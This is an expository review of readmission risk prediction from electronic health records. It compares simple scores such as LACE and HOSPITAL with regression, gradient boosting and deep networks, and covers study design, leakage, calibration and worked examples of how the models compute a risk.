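# Accuracy and explainability in predicting hospital readmission with deep learning on electronic health records

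## Hospital readmission, risk scores and the demand for reasons

A 30-day readmission is a new hospital admission, usually unplanned, within 30 days of a patient's discharge. Hospitals try to predict which patients will come back so they can offer extra help to those most likely to need it, such as a nurse's phone call or an early clinic visit. Since about 2010, a common tool has been a short score that a nurse can add up by hand. Researchers have since trained deep networks (neural networks with several layers) on the electronic health record (EHR), which contains a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests, measurements, visits and notes. These networks use far more information than a hand-added score, but their predictions come without reasons, and a clinician still has to decide whether to act on them.

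### Readmissions and their price

Jiang and Hensche (2023), in *Characteristics Of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions, 2016-2020*, counted 3.85 million readmissions in the United States in 2020, or 13.9 for every 100 hospital stays. The rate had changed little since 2016. They counted a return to any hospital for any cause, and treated a same-day transfer between hospitals as part of one stay. The rate varied widely by diagnosis and insurance. It was 3.6 per 100 after pregnancy and childbirth and 23.8 after a stay for a blood disease. Among the privately insured it was 8.5, compared with 17.0 among people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. The average readmission cost $16,300, compared with $14,500 for the average first stay, which puts the total cost of readmissions in 2020 at roughly $63 billion.

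Unplanned readmissions can also harm patients. MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes them as exposing patients to further risk of infection and complications, causing stress for families and contributing to loss of function, especially in older people. In traditional Medicare, 15.9% of stays in fiscal year 2024 were followed by a readmission. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate was 15.4%, up from 14.6% two years earlier.

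Since October 2012, Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. According to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the threat of lower payments is meant to push hospitals to coordinate care and to involve patients and their families in planning the discharge. CMS looks at six groups of patients: those with heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and those who have had a coronary bypass or a planned hip or knee replacement. For each group, CMS compares a hospital's unplanned readmissions with the number expected for its mix of patients, then compares the result with the median among hospitals that treat a similar share of low-income patients. Fortune (2020) reported that an excess in one group is enough for a penalty. The penalty is a cut of up to 3% in the hospital's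 base payments for all its traditional Medicare patients, including those outside the six groups.

When hospitals are judged against the median, most are penalized, though seldom heavily. The *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, reports an estimate that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals will be penalized in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, with penalties equal to 0.48% of their payments. Readmissions after sepsis will also count from fiscal year 2030.

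Hospitals could not have prevented all of these returns. A patient whose cancer progresses may need another admission whatever the ward did, while a patient who went home confused about a new drug might not have needed to come back. Such confusion is common. In the surveys that MedPAC reports, only 52% of patients strongly agreed that they understood their care when they left. Nobody knows precisely what share of readmissions is avoidable. Davis, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Effective hospital readmission prediction models using machine-learned features*, cite estimates from 10% to 60%. Donzé, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *International Validity of the “HOSPITAL” Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, used a computer algorithm to sort readmissions in four countries and classed two-thirds of them as potentially avoidable, which is above that range. The penalty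 formula counts every unplanned return, avoidable or not. A model can therefore predict readmission very well and still pick out many patients whom no follow-up program would have kept at home.

### The LACE and HOSPITAL scores

The best-known score came from Canada. van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010), in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death or unplanned readmission*, followed 4,812 patients after discharge, of whom 385 (8.0%) died or had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. They fitted a regression model to half of the patients and tested it on the other half. Four facts turned out to carry independent information, and their initials make the name LACE:

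- **L**ength of stay, for up to 7 points;
- **A**cuity of the admission, with 3 points if it was an emergency;
- **C**omorbidity, meaning the patient's other illnesses as weighted by a standard list called the Charlson index, for up to 5 points;
- **E**mergency department visits in the previous six months, for up to 4 points.

The total ranges from 0 to 19. In the original study, the expected risk was 2.0% for a total of 0 and 43.7% for a total of 19. Hospitals commonly treat a total of 10 or more as high risk.

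*Potentially avoidable 30-day hospital readmissions in medical patients* (Donzé, Aujesky and colleagues, 2013) introduced the HOSPITAL score, which was designed to predict only avoidable readmissions. The rationale is that effective help is expensive and should go to patients whose readmission it can prevent. The score's name is an acronym of its items: hemoglobin level, discharge from an oncology service, sodium level, whether the patient had a procedure, index type of admission (urgent or planned), number of admissions in the past year, and length of stay. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 intermediate, and 7 or more high.

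Both scores are in effect regressions with weights rounded to whole numbers. Anyone with the patient's chart can redo the sum and see which items contributed to it.

### Discrimination and calibration

The quality of a risk score depends on two separate properties. The first is discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

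In a hypothetical group of five patients, two are readmitted and three are not. A model had predicted risks of 30% and 10% for the two who are readmitted, and 20%, 15% and 5% for the other three. There are six ways to pair a readmitted patient with one who was not readmitted. The patient at 30% ranks above all three who were not readmitted, and the patient at 10% ranks above only the one at 5%. The model therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

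The two scores perform about that well on real patients. *Assessment of Machine Learning vs Standard Prediction Rules for Predicting Hospital Readmissions* (Morgan, Bame and colleagues, 2019) compared HOSPITAL and a slightly modified LACE on the same patients in three Maryland hospitals. Davis and colleagues computed LACE for a large part of Alberta's population.

| Score | Patients | Outcome | AUROC |
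|---|---|---|---|
| LACE (van Walraven and colleagues) | 4,812, Canada | Death or unplanned readmission | 0.68 |
| LACE (Davis and colleagues) | 428,669, Alberta | Any readmission | 0.66 |
| Modified LACE (Morgan and colleagues) | 10,732, Maryland | Unplanned readmission | 0.66 |
| HOSPITAL (Donzé and colleagues) | 117,065, four countries | Potentially avoidable readmission | 0.72 |
| HOSPITAL (Morgan and colleagues) | 10,732, Maryland | Unplanned readmission | 0.63 |

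The definition of the outcome varies between rows, so only the two Maryland rows are directly comparable. An AUROC of 0.66 is modest. At the usual cut-off of 10, the modified LACE score in Maryland flagged 34.4% of patients and identified 54.7% of readmissions. About 13% of all patients were readmitted, so roughly four in five flagged patients were not.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed readmission rates. Of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 32%, about 32 should be readmitted. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving all five risks in the example above leaves the AUROC at 0.67, because the order is the same, but the model then predicts half as many readmissions.

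Morgan and colleagues' machine-learning score ranked patients better than LACE, with an AUROC of 0.78 at discharge. The score is a number between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability. The top tenth of patients had scores of at least 0.167, and 37.5% of them were readmitted. The top twentieth had scores of at least 0.217, and 43.1% were readmitted. This means that about 32% of the patients between the two cut-offs were readmitted, so a doctor who read a score of 0.19 as a 19% risk would have greatly underestimated the chance of readmission. Morgan and colleagues warn that the score ranks patients and does not describe an individual's risk.

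Risk scores also tend to lose calibration when they are used in new populations. In Singapore, *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* reported unplanned readmission for 18.4% of patients with a LACE total of 10 or more, and 4.9% of those below. The review *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* gives a rate above 25% for the same cut-off. Because the same cut-off can correspond to quite different risks, a hospital that adopts a score from elsewhere has to check it against its own patients.

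### What a regression and a network do with the record

LACE uses four facts from a patient record that holds thousands. The record contains codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, numbers such as sodium levels and blood pressures, and a good deal of free text, including the discharge summary in which a doctor recounts the stay. Nearly all of it has a date or time attached. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found 25,809 different diagnosis codes, 12,575 procedure codes and 9,610 drug names in the records of a single US medical center. E11.9 is the code for type 2 diabetes without complications and E11.65 is the code for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, but a model that treats each code as a separate item receives no indication that the two are related.

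A regression model needs the record as a fixed list of variables. Somebody has to decide that "admissions in the past six months" is worth counting, and write the code that counts it. The model then multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For logistic regression, the standard kind for yes-or-no outcomes, the formula is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

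Here the x's are the patient's values and the b's are the weights. If the weight on previous admissions were 0.4, each extra admission would multiply the odds of readmission by about 1.5, regardless of the patient's other values. This makes the model easy to interpret, but it also means that an effect that depends on a combination of values (say, a low sodium level that matters only in heart failure) is missing unless somebody adds it by hand.

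A deep network can start from data much closer to the raw record. It turns each item, or token, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, so that later layers can respond to combinations and sequences of items. Training adjusts all the weights together until the predicted risks fit the outcomes of past patients. Nobody has to specify the useful combinations in advance, but the combinations the network learns have no names, and a prediction may depend on millions of weights at once. People call such a network a black box because an engineer can print every number in the calculation, but nobody can tell from those numbers why this patient's risk came out at 32%.

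### The supposed trade-off

Hospitals seem to face a choice between accuracy and explanation. A neural network may use more of the record and predict better, but a clinician who sees only "32% risk" doesn't learn why the model gave that number or what to do about it. The patient may have failing kidneys, a complicated new insulin schedule or nobody at home to help, and each calls for a different response. Wang, Bailey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Heterogeneity-Aware Regression with Nonparametric Estimation and Structured Selection for Hospital Readmission Prediction* that hospitals make little use of readmission models because most predict poorly and many are black boxes.

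The argument rests on two independent claims. The first is that the gain in accuracy exists. A network that beats LACE does not establish this, because LACE uses only four facts. The Alberta study shows how misleading that comparison can be, even though it involved no deep network. Its best model used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, and raised the AUROC from LACE's 0.66 to 0.83. But an ordinary logistic regression with a longer list of hand-made variables reached 0.75, so about half of the improvement came from using more of the record rather than from a new kind of model. A fair test compares a network with a regression that has access to the same data.

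The other claim, that missing reasons matter, depends on what the hospital wants the score for. A team that can make fifty follow-up calls a week needs to know which fifty patients to call, and a well-tested ranking might be enough. Morgan and colleagues intended their score for this sort of planning. A doctor deciding what to change for one patient before discharge needs more than that patient's place in a ranking.

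It is less clear that the readable scores supply it. When the HOSPITAL score appeared, 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical research, noted that it identifies patients at high risk but not anything that could be changed to lower that risk. For example, it counts admissions in the past year, which no one can change. LACE has the same weakness. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* points out that it leaves out social support, memory and thinking, and whether patients take their medicines, which a discharge team could do something about. A readable score does help staff catch mistakes. A nurse who sees that a LACE total of 12 includes points for an illness the patient never had can correct the total on the spot, but couldn't find that error if the only output were a 32% risk.

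## Defining the prediction and setting up a fair test

The AUROCs reported for LACE and HOSPITAL vary partly because researchers tested the scores on different outcomes. Anyone who builds or buys a readmission model has to decide which hospital stays to include, which returns count as readmissions, and when the model makes its prediction, and these choices can change the AUROC more than a better model would.

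Walsh and Hripcsak (2014), in *The effects of data sources, cohort selection, and outcome definition*, applied the same method to several versions of the readmission prediction task. They used LASSO regression, which is logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Their AUROC was 0.68 for a return with any diagnosis, 0.71 for a return with fainting and 0.92 for a return with heart failure. The heart failure figure is probably so high because most people in a hospital do not have heart failure, and a model can rank them below the heart failure patients even if it cannot predict which of those patients will return. When Walsh and Hripcsak kept only patients whose first stay and return had matching diagnoses, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

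### Which stays and which returns count

Including patients who are easy to rank also raises the AUROC, though more mildly. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018), a study led by Google, predicted readmission after 216,221 adult stays of at least 24 hours at two US medical centers. About a tenth of those stays fell under obstetrics and newborn care. *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models* (Iwagami, Inokuchi and colleagues, 2024) used records from 38 Japanese hospitals and excluded childbirth. New mothers seldom return, so almost any model will rank them near the bottom. The higher AUROC doesn't help a nurse judge which of two frail 80-year-olds is more likely to be readmitted.

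Researchers also drop patients whose records are incomplete. Iwagami and colleagues required results for ten basic blood tests and kept 72% of their initial discharges after all exclusions. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Columbia University's hospital records, required two years of history before the discharge and complete follow-up for 30 days after it. The history rule removes patients new to the hospital, who have the least data on record. A hospital could not apply the follow-up rule when running the model, because nobody has that information on the day of discharge. Rajkomar and colleagues were more careful about using later information. They kept patients who later left against medical advice, whom readmission studies usually exclude, because a model making predictions early in the stay could not identify them.

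Whether a readmission was planned also matters. A chemotherapy patient may already have the next admission booked, and a model that detects the booking is predicting something staff already know. CMS leaves some planned readmissions out of its penalty measures, but Rajkomar and colleagues note that no standard definition of "unplanned" exists, so studies can use different rules. They used a modified version of the CMS rules. The Swiss study *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* had to translate those rules into another country's coding system. In Japan, hospitals record directly whether an admission was planned.

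Nearly one-third of readmitted patients went to a different hospital, according to an analysis of 2023 data by Vizient, a hospital services company, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *5 factors driving readmissions to different hospitals*. CMS counts these returns, but a hospital's own records usually don't show them. Rajkomar's and Iwagami's teams both counted only returns to the same institution.

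| Source | Stays included | Returns counted | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS penalty measures | Six groups of Medicare patients | Any diagnosis, some planned returns excluded | Same or another acute care hospital |
| Rajkomar and colleagues | Adults, 24 hours or more | Unplanned, by modified CMS rules | Same institution |
| Iwagami and colleagues | Ten blood tests on record, no childbirth | Unplanned, as the hospital recorded it | Same hospital |
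| Pang and colleagues | Two years of history | Any cause, except on the day of discharge | Columbia's records |

Suppose 130 of 1,000 discharged patients are readmitted within 30 days, 43 of them to another hospital. The first hospital sees 87 readmissions and labels the other 43 patients "not readmitted". A model fitted to those labels will predict an average risk of 8.7% when the true rate is 13%. If the model's true AUROC is 0.77 and the 43 patients score like the others who were readmitted, the hospital will measure an AUROC of about 0.76, because it counts their high scores as false alarms. The drop may differ between models, since a network with access to addresses and visit histories might partly learn which patients live nearby and tend to use this hospital.

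Linking records across hospitals solves most of this problem. *Electronic medical record-based multicondition models* used a shared data service to track readmissions to any of 75 hospitals in North Texas.

### Deaths after discharge

If the outcome is readmission alone, a patient who dies at home five days after discharge counts as "not readmitted", the same as one who recovered, and a model that gave the patient a 60% risk of readmission is counted as wrong. Researchers describe death and readmission as competing risks because death can prevent a readmission from happening. Glance, Li and Dick (2017), in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, report that many clinicians think readmission measures penalize hospitals with low mortality for this reason.

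LACE and the North Texas group avoid the problem by predicting death or unplanned readmission as a single outcome. To find the deaths, the Texas researchers first checked each health system's own data for later visits that proved a patient was alive. They then searched the Social Security Death Index, a national file, for everyone still unaccounted for. This kind of analysis isn't possible where hospitals record deaths unevenly. *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission*, a study of patients with lung and heart disease, had this difficulty and reports that it may have overestimated readmission risk for the patients most likely to die.

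A patient who goes home to die may have a very high risk of the combined outcome of readmission or death, but no use for a program that prevents readmissions. It is better to report results for both the combined outcome and readmission alone, so that a hospital can see how much of a model's accuracy comes from predicting deaths.

### At admission or at discharge

A model that runs at discharge can use the length of stay, the last blood test results and the list of drugs the patient is taking home. At one of Rajkomar and colleagues' two hospitals, the AUROC was 0.73 at admission, 0.74 after 24 hours and 0.77 at discharge. Most of the accuracy was already present on the first day, even though the average record grew from about 138,000 tokens, or items, to 217,000 over the stay.

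A prediction made at discharge is better than one made at admission, but it leaves less time to act. Staff who learn on day one that a patient is at high risk can arrange a pharmacist's visit or talk to the family during the stay, whereas a score calculated at discharge can guide only the care that follows. LACE cannot be used at admission because it needs the length of stay. A comparison between two models means little unless both predict at the same point in the stay.

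### Billing codes and leakage

Leakage occurs when a model uses information during development that it will not have when it makes real predictions. This can easily happen by accident with old records, because the database holds everything about a stay together, regardless of when it was written.

Diagnosis codes are the most common case. Professional coders read a patient's notes and assign these codes for the bill. According to the practical guide *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, they typically do this after discharge, and the codes don't record when the diagnosis was made.

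Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how badly label leakage can mislead. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and predicted death during each stay from that stay's diagnosis codes alone. All three kinds of model they tested reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. In the regression model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220 and a code for brain death by about 113, but no model is needed to identify those patients. The researchers also reviewed 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict an event within the same stay. They found that 37 of them (40%) had used that stay's codes as inputs, despite a warning against this in the database's documentation.

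Leakage is less obvious in readmission studies because the readmission happens after the stay that the codes describe. But a model that runs at discharge cannot use codes that coders enter days later, so a study that includes them would overstate the model's accuracy on the ward. Coders can also revise codes later, including during disputes with insurers, so a final code may reflect information that nobody had at discharge.

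Rajkomar and colleagues left out the billing codes of the current stay for this reason. Iwagami and colleagues used diagnoses from insurance data, which is easier to defend because the responsible doctor records them at discharge in the Japanese system. A hospital would still have to check that these entries are complete before the model runs. It would have to do the same for the discharge summary, which a doctor may finish after the patient has left.

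Some hospitals mark whether a condition was already present on admission, but Ramadan and colleagues point out that the mark is available no earlier than the diagnosis code, because coders add it after they assign the code. They advise developers to set the moment of prediction first, and then to use only data that the EHR had stored by that moment. Codes from earlier stays and dated diagnoses from a problem list are usually safe. Ramadan and colleagues also want every published study to list when each type of input becomes available, so that a buyer could check for leakage without access to the data.

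### Splitting the records

A model can fit the patients it learned from almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore divide the records into three parts: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose its settings, and a test set that they use only for the final evaluation. Rajkomar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their records to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

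They split the data by patient rather than by stay, which matters because their 216,221 stays came from only 114,003 people. If three of a woman's stays are in the training set and a fourth is in the test set, a flexible model may do well on the fourth because it has in effect memorized her. A regression with ten variables can hardly do this, but a network that uses the whole record can, so splitting by stay favors the network. EHR foundation models are large networks first trained on many patients' records without a specific task. Their developers have to keep the test patients out of that first training too.

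Another weakness of a random split is that it mixes years together, while a hospital always uses a model on patients who come later than those it was trained on. Iwagami and colleagues trained on discharges from 2015 to 2017 and tested on 2018, and in that time the readmission rate fell from 6.8% to 6.4%. Coding can change more abruptly. In October 2015, US hospitals replaced their whole system of diagnosis codes, so a model trained on the old codes would have had to make predictions from records full of codes that were not in its training data.

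Splitting by date alone, however, lets the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. Iwagami and colleagues treated each admission as independent. The Taiwanese study *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data, and could not separate patients because the data had no patient identifier. Ramadan and colleagues split by date and then removed from the later sets anyone who also appeared in the training set. The drawback of this stricter method for readmission is that it removes many of the patients who return repeatedly, whom a real hospital will continue to see. It is probably best to test on all later discharges and report a separate result for patients new to the model.

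Repeat stays also raise the question of how many times to count one patient. Consider a man who leaves the hospital on March 1, returns from March 10 to 12 and again from March 25 to 28, and then stays well. Under Iwagami and colleagues' rule, he contributes three discharges, two of them followed by a return. Quality Reporting Center, a CMS contractor, explains that in most of the penalty measures, an admission within 30 days of a counted discharge does not start a new count. Under those measures, he contributes one discharge and one readmission.

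Some researchers keep only one stay per patient so that frequent visitors don't dominate the results. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) tried this in two ways on a public set of patient records in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*. When they kept each patient's earliest stay, 8.2% of stays were followed by a readmission. When they kept the latest, the rate fell to 0.5%, or about 20 of 3,718 patients, and they dropped the task. The rate is low almost by definition, because a patient's latest stay is the one with no later stay on record. Using the earliest stay avoids this problem but removes most of the history of past admissions, which is among the best predictors. A model that will score every discharge should be tested on every discharge, provided that the margins of error account for repeated patients.

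All these splits use one hospital system's data. External validation means testing the finished model, unchanged, at another hospital. Rajkomar and colleagues trained a separate model at each of two hospitals, so they showed that their method works at both but did not test whether a model trained in San Francisco works in Chicago. Even external validation results can be hard to interpret. *External validation of EPIC’s Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* tested the readmission model of Epic, a large American supplier of EHR software, at a Swiss hospital. To compare it with a Swiss method, the researchers had to exclude different patients than Epic's developers had, and they caution that this may have lowered the Epic model's accuracy.

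### What a fair baseline needs

A baseline is a simpler model that researchers compare with a new one. To find out whether a deep network is worth using, they should use the same patients and information for both models and put as much work into the baseline as into the network.

Rajkomar and colleagues' main baseline for readmission was a regression on the variables of the HOSPITAL score, while their network read a typical record of around 100,000 tokens. Some of the network's lead may therefore come from reading more of the record, as with a win over LACE. A baseline may also lack some of its own inputs. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* used HOSPITAL without hemoglobin or sodium values because they were unavailable. This may be the best option with such data, but a poor result would not be evidence against the full score.

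Readers can't easily see how much work went into a baseline model. Developers may take months to adjust a network and then run a regression once with the software's default settings. Iwagami and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same table of up to 1,543 variables and tuning each with the same automated procedure. They divided the training data into ten parts, tested each candidate setting on every part in turn, and kept the best. How the variables are prepared also affects a baseline's performance. When Gao and colleagues grouped thousands of detailed codes into 388 broader categories before counting them, their simple models improved on every task.

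A regression with many variables also needs a penalty against overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. Among 1,500 codes, a few rare ones will by chance occur mostly in patients who were readmitted. An ordinary regression gives those codes large weights, which makes its predictions for new patients worse. Iwagami and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison on Californian records by Jamei and colleagues that seems to show this. As the number of variables rose from 100 to 1,667, the network's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78 while the regression's fell from 0.72 to 0.66. More information should not make a well-built model worse. Iwagami and colleagues suspect that the regression had no penalty, and their own LASSO regression improved as they added variables. If they are right, much of the network's 0.12 lead came from a fault in the baseline.

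Iwagami and colleagues' own study has a small flaw of this general kind. They kept only codes that enough patients had in both the training and test years, so the test data influenced the choice of variables. The effect is probably slight, because they did not use outcomes to choose the codes and every model got the same list.

Finally, researchers should test the models on the same patients, because a paired comparison is much more precise. Iwagami and colleagues' gradient boosting model reached an AUROC of 0.764, and their LASSO regression reached 0.755. The two margins of error overlap, but a test that accounted for both models being scored on the same 118,074 discharges found that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The AUROC alone doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

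### From AUROC to patients found

A hypothetical set of 1,000 discharges can show what a difference in AUROC means on a ward. If 130 lead to readmission, about the rate in Rajkomar and colleagues' data, an alert that goes off for 10% of the other 870 produces 87 false alerts. Models can then be compared by how many of the 130 readmissions each catches with that same number of false alerts.

The AUROC alone does not settle this, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the scores are spread. The usual one is that they follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve in both groups, with equal spread, and that the curve for readmitted patients sits further to the right by a distance d, measured in standard deviations. Take one patient at random from each group. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference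 is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2), and therefore d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The alert threshold that 10% of the patients without a readmission exceed is 1.28 standard deviations above their mean. The share of readmissions above the same threshold is

share found = Φ(d − 1.28)

For an AUROC of 0.70, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.524 and d is 0.742. The share found is Φ(−0.54), or 29.5%, which is 38 of 130 patients. The table repeats the calculation for Rajkomar and colleagues' baseline and network at one hospital (AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.77) and for Iwagami and colleagues' LASSO regression and gradient boosting (0.755 and 0.764).

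| AUROC | d | Share of readmissions found | Readmissions found | All alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.742 | 29.5% | 38 | 125 | 30% |
| 0.755 | 0.976 | 38.0% | 49 | 136 | 36% |
| 0.764 | 1.017 | 39.6% | 51 | 138 | 37% |
| 0.77 | 1.045 | 40.6% | 53 | 140 | 38% |

A model at 0.77 finds 15 more patients per 1,000 discharges than one at 0.70, while a model at 0.764 finds two more than one at 0.755. Part of the larger gain comes from sending 140 alerts instead of 125. If limited to 125 alerts, the better model finds about 49 readmissions, still 11 more than the weaker one.

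Real scores do not follow the curve exactly. Morgan and colleagues' score had an AUROC of 0.78, and about 13% of patients were readmitted. From those figures, the formula predicts a readmission rate of about 44% among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, but the actual rate was 37.5%. The formula is good enough to judge whether a difference in AUROC is worth discussing, but a hospital should ask for the count from real patients.

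### Precision, calibration and patient groups

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, measured here at an alert rate the hospital could handle. The right rate depends on what follow-up costs and achieves. Some researchers report the inverse of precision, which is the number of patients staff must assess to find one true case. That number is 2.6 at a precision of 38% and 3.3 at 30%.

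Precision, unlike the AUROC, depends heavily on how common readmission is. With the AUROC at 0.77 and the same 10% false-alert rate, precision is 38% when 13% of patients return, but 22% at the Japanese rate of 6.4%. The review *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* found published readmission rates from 0.7% to 34.6%. Some researchers balance their data by discarding non-readmitted patients until the two groups are equal in size. Doing so in the test set would raise the precision in this example to 80%, which a ward would not see in practice. Pang and colleagues kept the true proportions for that reason.

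Calibration should be reported separately. One common check compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate. If a model still predicts the 6.8% of earlier years when the rate has dropped to 6.4%, its average prediction is too high by about a sixteenth. Another check, the calibration slope, shows whether the predictions are spread too widely. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low. The model that does better on one check may do worse on the other. In Iwagami and colleagues' data, gradient boosting tended to be closer on the average and LASSO regression on the slope. Clinicians also need a plot of predicted against observed risk, which shows how accuracy varies with risk. In the same study, the plot shows that all the models were accurate for low-risk patients, but for high-risk patients gradient boosting and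 LASSO regression predicted too many readmissions and the deep network too few. Calibration errors do the most harm for high-risk patients because their predictions trigger the alerts.

Calibration can also drift after a model goes into use, which a single test before purchase will not reveal. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for three hospital complications over time and found that calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. The paper suggests this may have happened because discharge codes defined those two outcomes, and coding habits change.

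A study should also report all of these results separately for different groups of patients. A model can achieve a respectable overall AUROC by distinguishing surgical patients from cancer patients, yet rank patients poorly within each group, as Walsh and Hripcsak's heart failure result suggests. Besides the usual comparisons by age, sex and ethnicity, Pang and colleagues call for results by how much health care a patient uses. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has a short record, and a model may treat the lack of recorded illness as good health. Counting only returns to the same hospital can hide this failure. If patients in one group more often go elsewhere when they fall ill again, the records will show few readmissions for them, and a model that underestimates their risk will appear well calibrated.

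## Building the conventional and interpretable models

Regression and gradient boosting both take the record as a table, with one row for each discharge and one column for each variable. The simplest way to fill the table is to count codes. Gao and colleagues sort diagnosis and drug codes into broad categories, such as ischemic heart disease or beta blockers, and divide the time before the prediction into two windows: the last year, and everything earlier. The entry for patient i, category g and window w is

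n(i, g, w) = Σⱼ 1[code j belongs to category g and its date falls in window w]

The sum runs over all the codes in the patient's record, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a woman's record contains E11.9 twice and E11.65 once in the last year, and E11.9 four times before that. Both codes are for type 2 diabetes, so her row has a 3 under "diabetes, last year" and a 4 under "diabetes, earlier". With 388 categories and two windows, each patient's row has 776 numbers.

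The counts don't record the order of events within a window, so a row is the same whether a kidney problem came before or after a new drug. Gradient boosting on these counts, without test results or procedures, still reached an AUROC of 0.741 for readmission. The five most influential variables all came from the last year.

Test results and drug names take more preparation. Najafi and colleagues grouped laboratory tests into eight categories, mostly by organ system. For each category, they recorded how many tests the patient had, how many were abnormal, and the percentage abnormal. They reduced drug entries to their ingredients, so that "metformin 500 mg" became "metformin", and dropped the roughly 28% of prescription records that matched no ingredient in their drug vocabulary. The finished table had 23,430 columns, and 99.8% of its entries were zero. Every column has a name that a doctor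 would recognize, which is the first requirement for an interpretable model.

### Logistic regression and the LASSO penalty

The weighted sum z in a logistic regression is the log-odds, meaning the logarithm of risk / (1 − risk). To find the weights, a computer minimizes the loss

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i returned and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the predicted risk. A patient who returned adds 0.1 to the loss if the predicted risk was 90%, and 3.0 if it was 5%, so confident mistakes cost the most.

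LASSO regression minimizes the same loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

L + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight slightly away from zero increases the penalty by λ times the distance moved. If the move improves the fit by less than that, the best weight is exactly zero and the variable drops out of the model. Another common penalty uses the squares of the weights. It barely increases near zero, so it shrinks the weights but keeps nearly every variable. Developers tune λ on the training data after putting all variables on the same scale. Otherwise, the penalty for using a patient's body weight would depend on whether the hospital recorded it in pounds or kilograms.

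Here is the finished calculation for an invented patient:

| Item | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.4 |
| Two admissions in the past year | +0.9 |
| Emergency admission | +0.3 |
| Low hemoglobin | +0.2 |
| Total | −1.0 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.0), or about 27%. If none of the three facts applied, it would be 8%. As with a LACE total, staff can correct the sum by hand, for example by subtracting the 0.3 if the admission was in fact planned.

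The contributions are exact in log-odds, but in percentage points they depend on the order in which the facts are added. Past admissions raise the risk from 8% to 18% (10 points) if they are added first, and from 13% to 27% (14 points) if they are added last. A display that gives each fact its own percentage therefore has to use a convention for dividing up the total.

### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting uses many small decision trees to find combinations of variables, and effects that don't follow a straight line, without anyone adding columns for them. A decision tree sorts patients into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had two or more admissions in the past year. Each final group, or leaf, has a number attached. Training goes like this:

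1. Give every patient the same log-odds, taken from the overall readmission rate.
2. Subtract each patient's predicted risk from the outcome (1 or 0) to get the error.
3. Fit a small tree that puts patients with similar errors in the same leaf.
4. Add a fraction of each leaf's correction to the log-odds of the patients in it.
5. Recalculate the errors and repeat, often hundreds of times.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are readmitted, so the model starts by predicting a 10% risk for everyone. The first tree separates 200 patients with two or more past admissions, 50 of whom are readmitted, from the other 800. The average error among the 200 is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. Dividing by 0.10 × 0.90 converts this to a correction of 1.67 in log-odds. With a step size of 5%, the model adds only 0.08 to these patients' log-odds, which raises their predicted risk from 10% to 10.8%. Later trees continue the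 correction. Small steps limit each tree's influence, which reduces overfitting.

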